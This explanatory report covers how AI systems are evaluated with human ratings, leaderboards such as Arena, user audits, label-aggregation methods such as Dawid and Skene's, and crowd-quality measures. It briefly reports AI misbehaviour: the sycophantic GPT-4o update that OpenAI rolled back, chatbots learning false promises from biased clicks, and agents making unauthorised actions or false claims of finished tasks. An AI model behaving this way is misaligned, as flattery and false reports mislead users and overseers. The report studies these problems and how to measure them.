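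By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
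- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and expert testers' impressions carry more weight.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Training gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The two accounts were written too early to show whether these commitments worked. The first commitment matters most for oversight because it lets a few experts overrule a large number of user clicks.

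### Whose judgments are missing

Even honest, careful ratings can mislead a company if the people who give them differ from those who don't. In an invented example, the retailer's chatbot answers 10,000 customers a day, and 500 of its answers are wrong. Two percent of the customers who like their answer click thumbs up, and 10 percent of those who dislike it click thumbs down.

| Answer | Number | Clicks |
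|---|---|---|
| Right and welcome | 9,000 | 180 up |
| Right but unwelcome, such as a justified refusal | 500 | 50 down |
| Wrong but welcome, such as a false promise | 400 | 8 up |
| Wrong, and the customer notices | 100 | 10 down |

The retailer hears from only 248 customers, about 2.5% of the total. Five out of six thumbs-down clicks are on correct answers. Most wrong answers receive no click, and the few clicks on false promises are all positive. Training the chatbot on these clicks would teach it to avoid justified refusals and keep making false promises.

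People who are harmed without using the system do not appear in its ratings. During the San Francisco blackout, a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A company that relied on its passengers' ratings would not have heard from the ambulance crew or the patient. The company needs a separate way for non-users to report harm, though they may not know which company's system was responsible.

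Rare harms are also easy to miss. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm. An A/B test with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a case, yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be 5,000 cases weekly. If 1% of users rated their conversations, the people harmed would account for about 50 of the 5 million ratings, and some of those 50 might be thumbs-up from people who had not yet realised that the advice was bad.

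Ratings can also miss common harms that take time to appear. A user may rate financial advice within seconds but discover months later that it was wrong. The retailer could follow up a random sample of conversations after a few weeks, which would reach some of the users who never leave a rating and allow time for mistakes to appear.

### Arena and its public ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and had collected more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names then appear. Votes cast after that do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

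IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503 in the week of 16–22 November 2026. On the usual scale for such scores, a 24-point lead means that voters would prefer the first model about 53% of the time, so small differences in voters' taste can change the order. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would rarely change the result. The MT-bench ranking, which used expert raters and carefully written prompts, was noticeably more stable.

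AI companies can also use the site to choose which version of a model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from two million comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many private versions but published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

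Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points either way. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 16 and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models scored between them.

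Arena replied that these two scores were within the margin of error. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher score benefits from such errors. Arena's point about the size of the gain is stronger. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested much larger gains, but the results depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

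New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that appeals to voters without being more accurate, because the new voters are likely to share the same tastes. Arena considers helping companies find their best models a benefit of private testing, but whether it is depends on how well votes measure quality. After Meta entered a version of Llama 4, Arena said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI, which sells human ratings, checked 500 of Arena's votes and disagreed with 52%. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise Arena because the two compete for customers.

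Companies also receive data from the site that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result does not show how much a model would gain in the live ranking, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

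Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began labelling scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions before release and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for a fixed limit on the number of private versions and for publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

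Organised groups of voters can also distort a public ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in one group of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Arena also adjusts some scores for style. It can correct only for influences it can measure, and a false claim that most voters believe is much harder to detect.

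The site has begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents based on users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file, express disapproval or try again. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures could reveal problems that a choice between two answers would miss, but a download still counts as a success if the user doesn't notice that the file is faulty.

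Arena earns income from companies whose models it ranks. The Next Web reported that its annualised revenue from detailed evaluations, which it sells to AI companies and other businesses, had reached $100 million. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. These sales are a reason to want outsiders to check the rankings, though they are not evidence that Arena favours its customers. Arena publishes its ranking method and part of its data, which makes some checks possible.

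### Users who look for faults together

The users who complained about GPT-4o found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, but they were working without a plan. A structured user audit gives people a shared task, a way to compare results and a route to staff who can act on them. Platforms such as WeAudit, which Eslami presented at Dagstuhl, are meant to provide this. Members of a marginalised community may recognise an insult or dangerous assumption that a developer or expert auditor would not think to test for.

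An audit can also reveal faults that no single user could see. Suppose some of the retailer's customers suspect that its chatbot treats claims in Spanish less favourably. One rejected claim proves little, because it may have been weak, so the customers submit each of 100 test claims in both English and Spanish.

| Chatbot's decisions | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Approves both versions | 55 |
| Approves only the English version | 25 |
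| Approves only the Spanish version | 5 |
| Rejects both versions | 15 |

If language made no difference, the 30 claims with conflicting decisions should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. Thumbs-down clicks would probably not reveal this pattern, because each customer normally sees only one version of one claim.

Volunteers tend to look for problems they have met or heard about, so an audit can miss problems that affect groups nobody invited. The retailer could recruit people from groups that rarely complain and pay them for their time. The audit shows that the chatbot treats the two languages differently, but only staff can find the cause or switch the chatbot off. The retailer should therefore name someone who must reply to participants about their findings and has the authority to stop the chatbot from deciding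 claims in Spanish until it is fixed.

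## Estimating who is right without an answer key

The retailer's language audit compared the chatbot's decisions with one another, so nobody had to know which claims were valid. But organisations often want to find that out. Suppose the retailer pays a crowd to judge thousands of old refund claims, with several raters for each claim. A majority vote gives careful raters the same influence as those who click at random. The retailer would like to give the careful raters more influence, but it doesn't have the right answers to check them against. Statisticians have developed methods that use the pattern of agreement between raters to estimate both the right answers and which raters are careful.

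### Weighting votes by reliability

The calculation is easiest if the retailer already knows how reliable each rater is. Ana judges 90% of claims correctly, and Ben and Carl each judge 60% correctly. Half of all claims are valid, and the three make their mistakes independently. Ana calls a claim valid, while Ben and Carl call it invalid.

- If the claim is valid, Ana is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
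- If the claim is invalid, Ana is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

Ana's answer explains the votes four times as well, so the claim is valid with probability 80%, against the majority.

Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p), where p is the rater's accuracy. Ana's vote multiplies them by 9, and Ben's and Carl's by 1.5 each. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote gets the weight

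weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ana's weight is 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41, so it would take six raters like Ben to outvote her. A rater who guesses between two answers has a weight of 0. A rater who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), no rule does better than a weighted vote if the weights are accurate and the raters err independently.

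If one answer is more common than the other, the calculation starts from the odds between them instead of even odds. At the retailer, 2% of refund decisions are wrong, so the odds that a decision is wrong start at 1 to 49. A flag from the checker described earlier, which catches 80% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of right ones, multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16. A pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. The probability that the decision is wrong is 52% after two flags and one pass, and 99% after three flags.

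### The Dawid and Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were working on patient records, where observers can disagree and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their method gives each rater a table of errors, which lists how often the rater gives each possible answer for each possible truth. It then works in rounds:

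1. To start, take the majority answer on each item as its provisional label.
2. Fill in each rater's table by comparing the rater's answers with the provisional labels. Also count how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each label for each item, as in the calculation for Ana, Ben and Carl.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels. An item that is 70% likely to be valid counts as 0.7 of a valid item and 0.3 of an invalid one.
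5. Stop when the estimates barely change, for example by less than 0.001.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl judge 100 claims, and the retailer knows nothing about their accuracy. All three agree on 34 claims. Carl disagrees with the other two on 24, Ben on 24 and Ana on 18. In each of these four groups of claims, the majority answer is "valid" for half the claims and "invalid" for the other half.

The majority calls 50 claims valid. Ana agrees on 41 of these, so her table starts at 82% correct. Ben and Carl each agree on 38, or 76%. The figures for invalid claims are the same. When only Ana calls a claim valid, the votes have probability 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047 if the claim is valid and 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104 if it is invalid. The majority is therefore right with probability 69%, down from the 100% the method first assumed.

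| Who disagrees | Claims | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Round 6 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34 | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| Carl | 24 | 82% | 77% | 90% |
| Ben | 24 | 82% | 77% | 90% |
| Ana | 18 | 69% | 49% | 20% |

From the sixth round on, the method chooses Ana's answer when she disagrees with the other two. Its final estimates of accuracy are 90% for her and 60% for each of them. It infers this from how often each pair agrees. Ana agrees with Ben on 58 claims and with Carl on 58, but Ben and Carl agree on only 52, barely more than two people guessing at random would. If the estimates are correct, following Ana gets 90% of claims right, compared with 79% for following the majority. The counts in this example fit the accuracies perfectly, which real votes never do.

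Dawid and Skene call their procedure "slow but sure". In this example it needs several hundred rounds to get close to the final estimates. A program that stopped once no error rate changed by more than 0.001 between rounds would estimate Ana's accuracy at about 82%, though it would choose the same labels.

As Li and Yu point out, the method may settle on estimates that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. There is also always a second solution that fits the votes equally well, in which every label is reversed, Ana is wrong 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each wrong 60% of the time. Starting from the majority answer steers the method away from this solution, on the assumption that most raters are right more often than not.

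### Fewer numbers per rater, or more

Each rater's error table contains two unknown numbers when there are two possible labels and 20 when there are five. Li and Yu warn that the full model often overfits small datasets. The one-parameter version gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. It needs much less data, but it cannot describe a rater who recognises valid claims easily and misses most invalid ones.

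Other versions allow for the difficulty of each item. Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, describe one called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability and each item an easiness:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. Easiness is always positive, so even on the hardest item a capable rater does no worse than a coin toss. The formula therefore cannot represent items that lead most capable raters to the same wrong answer, as forged receipts do. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) shows another such item, a photograph in which people often mistake a black cat's face for the horns of a deer. GLAD estimates difficulty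 from the votes alone, without using the image.

### How much the methods gain on real data

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, compared 17 methods on five sets of human answers, four of which had fixed options. The table shows how often a majority vote and three of the other methods chose the right option. The one-parameter method is called ZenCrowd.

| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | ZenCrowd | GLAD | Dawid and Skene |
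|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| What age rating suits a website? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 36.1% |

No method was best on every set, but Dawid and Skene's, by then almost 40 years old, and two direct extensions of it did best overall on these four. The product task shows why full error tables can help. Raters were much better at spotting different products than identical ones, because one visible difference rules out a match, while confirming a match requires comparing every feature. Accuracy understates the gain on this task, because about 88% of the pairs were different products and a program that always answered "different" would be nearly as accurate as the majority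 vote. On the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds the true matches without adding false ones, Dawid and Skene's method reached 72% and the majority vote 59%.

In the fifth set, people rated the emotion in a text on a scale from −100 to 100. A plain average beat all the more elaborate methods, probably because those methods estimated the raters' quality badly.

A newer comparison is less favourable to Dawid and Skene's method. *A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used 20 datasets, including some from the earlier comparison. On average, the majority vote was right on 81.5% of items, the one-parameter method on 82.4% and Dawid and Skene's on 82.7%. Dawid and Skene's method did better on 14 datasets and worse on six, and its lead over the majority vote was not statistically significant.

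Yang and colleagues also scored the majority vote at 76% with a smaller answer key, on what appears to be the same set of website ratings. The 36% in the earlier comparison may therefore depend as much on the answer key as on the raters.

Weighting raters by their estimated reliability helps little when they are about equally reliable, since equal weights are then nearly correct. It can reduce accuracy when each rater has judged only a few items. In one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, 461 people gave 1,720 labels, an average of fewer than four each, but Dawid and Skene's method had to estimate 20 numbers for each person's error table. The method was right on 79.7% of the items, and the majority vote on 88.4%. In another dataset with the same number of items and possible labels, people gave 55 labels each on average, and the two methods did equally well.

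Short records would be a problem even with an answer key, because a rater who is right 60% of the time still gets at least eight out of ten items right about one time in six, and so can pass for a good one. But short records may not explain every loss. In the largest set, people gave about 290 labels each on average, and Dawid and Skene's method still trailed the majority vote by almost 6 points. Many of those people may still have had short records, because Zheng and colleagues found that a few people usually do most of the work.

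### Shared misconceptions and copied answers

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose five raters judge 100 claims, 30 of which involve gift cards. Three raters wrongly believe that the retailer never refunds gift cards, and the other two know that it does. Everyone is right about the remaining 70 claims. The three misinformed raters are the majority on every gift-card claim, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the two informed raters at 70%, the reverse of the true figures. More claims of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in these wrong estimates.

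Copying has a similar effect. Suppose a rater who is right 80% of the time calls a claim valid, a rater who is right 70% of the time calls it invalid, and a third person copies the second answer. A retailer that treats all three as independent would calculate a 58% probability that the claim is invalid, but if it counted the copied answer only once, it would calculate a 63% probability that the claim is valid. Estimating the reliabilities from the votes makes the error worse, because two people who always agree are always the majority of three. The method would start by rating them both as perfect and never revise that estimate.

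Some methods also try to estimate the dependence between raters. One of them, EBCC, had the highest average accuracy in Yang and colleagues' comparison, 83.9%, and its lead over the majority vote was statistically significant. But it requires careful tuning, and it took more than four hours on the largest set, compared with 37 seconds for Dawid and Skene's method.

Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. Such a model has a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges, which measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. If this tendency is the same whatever the right answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights corrected for the dependence between judges. If the tendency varies with the right answer, the amount of agreement also provides evidence about which answer is right.

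The proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues uses an extreme case in which each judge flags half of the bad items and half of the good ones, so a single judge's flag reveals nothing. On bad items, however, most judges agree, either to flag the item or not to, while on good items they split about evenly. A weighted vote therefore does no better than chance, but a rule that measures how much the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. Real judges are unlikely to vote in such a clear pattern, but the team also reports better results than the classical methods in tests with six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summaries.

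### Asking what other people will say

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a different approach, the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people chose another.

Suppose the retailer asks 100 raters whether it refunds gift cards. Sixty say no, and they expect 90% of the others to say no. Forty say yes, but they know many people are unaware of the policy, so they expect only 30% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The actual share is 40%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

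The rule works here because the informed raters know about the misconception, while the misinformed ones don't know they are missing something. It would fail if the informed raters thought the policy was common knowledge. If they expected 90% to say yes, the average prediction would rise to 42%, slightly above the actual share, and the rule would select "no". The rule also cannot help if nobody knows the right answer, and it requires every rater to answer an extra question.

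The rule has not transferred easily to language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) calculates the predictions from correlations between models' answers, and proves that under its assumptions the rule does worse on average than a majority vote. In one of its examples, the majority is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular answer with probability 3/4. An inverted version, which uses what the prediction would have been if the other models had answered differently, is always right in that example. This result depends on the paper's assumptions and is not evidence against using the rule with people.

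Small panels are another obstacle, because the standard calculation assumes a large one. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried the idea on three AI markers, so it had to average the models' predicted marks instead, and it treats the results as exploratory.

Peer prediction, a related idea, scores the participants instead of choosing an answer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model earns a higher score the more its answers help an expert model predict other models' answers.

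### Combining AI judges

Unlike human crowds, AI judges can all rate every item, but the test sets may be small. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) gives the example of a collection of 360 chatbot replies with human ratings. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate 20 numbers per judge from such a set, and it ignores that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

Ahn's method, AGORA, uses that order and needs only five numbers for each judge. One measures how strongly the judge's ratings rise with the quality of the item, and the other four mark where the judge moves from one rating to the next, which allows for strict and lenient judges. AGORA also uses ratings of one trait, such as coherence, to improve its estimates of a related trait, such as relevance. On three datasets, its scores matched human ratings more closely than the scores from the other methods Ahn tested.

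Ahn also works out when estimating the judges' reliability is more accurate than taking a plain average. The plain average loses some accuracy because it ignores differences between judges, and this loss stays the same however many items there are. AGORA's loss from estimation errors roughly halves each time the number of items doubles. If AGORA loses four times as much as the plain average with 100 items, the two are about equally accurate at 400, and AGORA is more accurate beyond that. The more the judges differ, the fewer items AGORA needs to outperform the plain average.

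AGORA assumes that judges err independently once the quality of an item is fixed, so it inherits any bias they all share, and language models often share biases. The votes alone don't reveal such biases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, based on how evenly the votes split, is zero for every unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong.

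A limited number of human labels can supply information that the votes lack. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) cite researchers who consider known answers essential when raters share a systematic bias, and add that known answers help most when each item has few labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) argues for using such labels to correct the scores of all the AI judges rather than to pick a smaller panel. The retailer would need labels from someone who knows the gift-card policy, on a sample that includes some gift-card claims.

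## What improves the quality of crowd judgments

Statistical methods can only work with the answers raters give. An organisation can also improve those answers by asking more people, choosing and testing them, paying them differently or giving them clearer instructions. Many of the classic experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, often for a few cents each.

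### How many labels an item needs

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* how many non-experts it takes to match one expert. Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 headlines for six emotions and for overall tone. The researchers averaged the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on, and measured how closely each average followed the ratings of a group of experts. It took an average of four workers to match one expert, but the number varied widely.

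| Rating | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|
| Anger, disgust, sadness | 2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 5 |
| Joy | 7 |
| Surprise | 9 |
| Fear | More than 10 |

The figure of four is therefore not a general rule. An expert could also be easy to match, since each expert's ratings for surprise correlated at only 0.46 on average with those of the other experts. In another test, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. A vote among ten of them was right 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91–96% agreement that earlier studies had found among experts.

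A project can spend its labelling budget on relabelling old items or on labelling new ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared the two by training a program on labels from simulated raters. When the raters were right 60% of the time and the program already had 100 examples, relabelling the old examples helped more. When the raters were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples, labelling new ones helped more. Relabelling is also a better use of money when items are expensive to obtain. When the raters were right 60% of the time and an item cost three times as much as a label, five labels per item beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

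Relabelling the items on which raters are most evenly split can waste most of the budget. If raters are right 60% of the time, the majority answer in a 600 to 400 vote is almost certainly correct, while three identical votes are wrong 23% of the time. Yet this method would relabel the first item before the second. Sheng and colleagues' best method combined an estimate of how likely the current label was to be wrong with the trained program's own uncertainty. The resulting programs were 79.5% accurate on average, compared with 73.7% when the researchers relabelled items in turn.

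Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, similarly stopped asking raters about an item once the estimated confidence in its label reached 90%. In their simulation, this gave more accurate labels than a majority vote and needed fewer raters. But both teams simulated raters who erred independently. If most raters share a misconception, another label will probably repeat the mistake, and a rule that stops collecting labels when raters agree will stop too early.

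### Screening and training

A large crowd may do no better than a few of its members. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, ranked workers by their answers to ten questions and then looked for the best group. For questions with two answers, they give each group of n workers the score

score = sum of (2w − 1)² over the group / √n

where w is a worker's accuracy. A higher score means a lower guaranteed limit on the group's error rate. Three workers who are each right 90% of the time score 1.11. Adding five who are right 60% of the time reduces the score to 0.75, because they contribute little information and more noise.

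Weighting votes by accuracy would avoid this problem if the organisation knew everyone's accuracy exactly. But ten questions give only a rough estimate, so Li and Liu's method also deducts points for uncertainty. On simulated and real data, the groups it chose had fewer than ten workers and did about as well as much larger groups, and sometimes better.

Workers' self-descriptions are less useful. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one specific person or anyone in general. Workers on the recruitment site Prolific who listed English language as a skill were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Seven local linguistics students did better, at 80.8%, but the difference could be due to chance.

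The Prolific workers earned £15 an hour, which is high for the site. Even so, Hartmann kept only 18 of the 41 self-described experts as comparable to good student assistants, which more than doubled the cost of each usable label. The selected group, which also included two students, was right 78.5% of the time. This figure is inflated because Hartmann chose the group partly by its accuracy on the same task.

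A good record on the site does not guarantee accurate work either. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) required workers to have an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 3,000 tasks, watch a training video and pass a test. The workers sorted parts of medical abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". Many were right only 20–30% of the time, when random guessing would give 20%.

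### Gold questions and how they fail

A gold question has a known answer, so it can be used to test workers. In one study, He and colleagues used a version of this method after training and a test had failed to screen out many poor workers. A doctoral student labelled ten of the 50 abstracts in each batch and used them to help identify workers who were careless or guessing. The researchers barred those workers from later batches and, in the most successful version, also discarded all the work they had already done.

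An approach that required a trained person to label a fifth of the material raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 44.2% to 49.0%, but raised the accuracy of the one-parameter version of Dawid and Skene's method from 51.7% to 81.5%.

Gold questions fail if workers recognise them, because workers can then be careful on those questions and guess on the rest. Suppose one in ten of the retailer's claims is a gold question, drawn from a set of 20. A rater who judges 400 claims sees each gold question twice on average, and raters can also share lists of them. In the study by He and colleagues, workers could not tell the test items apart from the others because they were ordinary abstracts from the current batch.

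The test questions may also cover only easy cases. An organisation tends to pick claims whose answers it is sure of, so the retailer might include no forged receipts. A rater who approves every forgery would then get a perfect score. Burke and Klein add that a worker's answers to a few test questions may not be typical of their other answers, and that reliability can change after the test.

Gold questions can also count against workers who answer correctly, if the expert label is wrong. In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers chose which meaning of "president" a passage used. The crowd's vote differed from the experts' label only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president that the experts had labelled as referring to the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label, so they would have been marked wrong if the sentence had been a gold question.

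Some questions have no single right answer. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as general statements about any person, which another part of the instructions seemed to support. Accepting that answer would have raised the selected group's accuracy by 1.1 points. Hartmann later revised the categories.

The harm can be greater when raters must reach a pass mark to stay. Suppose a rater must get nine of ten gold questions right, and careful people split evenly on two of them. A rater who answers the other eight correctly still fails a quarter of the time. Those who pass are also more likely to share the retailer's reading of doubtful claims, so the test makes the crowd more alike. The retailer could reduce this problem by having several experts answer each question separately and keeping only the questions on which they agree,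 as long as some difficult ones remain.

### Clearer instructions

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how much disagreement among labellers comes from the instructions. The three doctoral students separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one task, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules about what to include and how to handle mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

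The researchers wrote the new rules and had seen the texts before, which may explain part of the gain. But most of the recent AI models they tested also agreed more closely with the researchers under the new rules, which suggests that the instructions helped. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

Some texts remain ambiguous under any rules, and for these Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 60 of 100 chatbot answers are clearly helpful, 25 are clearly unhelpful and 15 could reasonably be either, the share of helpful answers is between 60% and 75%. Forcing raters to choose would produce a single figure that looks more precise than it is.

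The design of the screen may also matter. He and colleagues gave two groups of workers the same instructions on different screens. One screen was basic, and the other had colour-coded labels and a delay to discourage rushing. After the researchers removed poor workers, the best method was 67.5% accurate with the basic screen and 81.5% accurate with the other. However, a plain majority vote was slightly more accurate with the basic screen, so the results do not show that the colour-coded screen made every worker more careful.

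### Pay and bonuses

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people who were paid more for a task did more of it but were no more accurate. In the experiment, which Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes from a talk by Watts, people put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order at one of three rates of pay. Mason and Watts suggested that people judge what their work is worth by what they are offered, so higher pay does not feel like a reason to try harder.

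Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money can improve quality on some tasks. They paid workers 50 cents and offered some an extra dollar for accurate work.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typing errors in an article | Yes | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between images | Yes | More correct answers |
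| Copying out handwriting | No | Little or none |
| Transcribing speech with strong accents | No | None |

Workers already copied 95% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but listening for longer did not seem to help.

Ho and colleagues explain the results with a model in which workers weigh extra effort against the extra pay they expect from it. Suppose careful reading raises a worker's chance of a bonus from 30% to 80% but takes effort that the worker values at 40 cents. A dollar bonus makes careful reading worthwhile because it adds 50 cents to expected pay. A five-cent bonus adds only 2.5 cents, and in the experiment a bonus of that size made no noticeable difference. If effort does not improve the work, as with the accents, even a large bonus gives no reason to try harder.

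Paying everyone the extra dollar unconditionally also led workers to find 1.3 more typing errors. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts, but Ho and colleagues suggest that workers feared rejection and worked harder when they had more to lose. In support of this, workers found 1.5 fewer when the researchers promised the base pay to anyone who found at least one error. The bonus for accuracy cost less, at 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50.

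Before offering raters a bonus, an organisation can run a small trial at a fixed rate of pay and check whether people who take longer do better. If they do not, a bonus is unlikely to help. It also matters what raters must do to earn the bonus. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. But on a question that most people get wrong, this scheme would give an informed rater a reason to repeat the common mistake.

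### Having someone else review the labels

Review is most informative when the reviewer has not seen the first answer. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a German hate-speech dataset without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

Reviewing only the doubtful items saves work. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts that several AI models disagree on, and *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that passes its least certain items to human raters. Neither approach is likely to find mistakes that everyone agrees on. In the hate-speech data, the expert rejected about 4% of the unanimous labels, and a reviewer who read only split votes would have seen none of these. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed items would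 show how common such cases are.

### Crowds combined with AI models

The study by He and colleagues is also the best-known comparison of a carefully run crowd with a language model. They collected the data in 2023, so the GPT-4 results are out of date. The crowd supplied 20 labels per item on each of the two screens, and a biomedical expert's labels served as the answer key.

| Source of labels | Accuracy |
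|---|---|
| Crowd, best method | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| The doctoral student who checked the workers | 85.9% |
| Crowd and GPT-4, best combination | 87.5% |

The combination helped because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four categories. But only 2 of 16 combinations beat GPT-4 alone, and adding workers generally made the combined labels worse. An organisation without the expert's answers would not have known which combination to choose.

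Crowds have less to add when newer models are available. In Hartmann's test, the best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote among the students and self-described experts. Only one of the 73 people did better than the model, scoring 95.7% on a subset of the items. Nakamura and colleagues found that most of their 13 models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another, while their 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less.

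If the retailer had one verdict from such a crowd and one from such a model, a vote weighted by overall accuracy would always follow the model. The crowd could improve the result only if the retailer knew which kinds of item the crowd judged better. Hartmann's results may include an example. The best model was less accurate when "they" meant one specific person than when it meant a group, while the selected people were about equally accurate on both. But even when "they" meant one specific person, the model was not significantly worse than the people.

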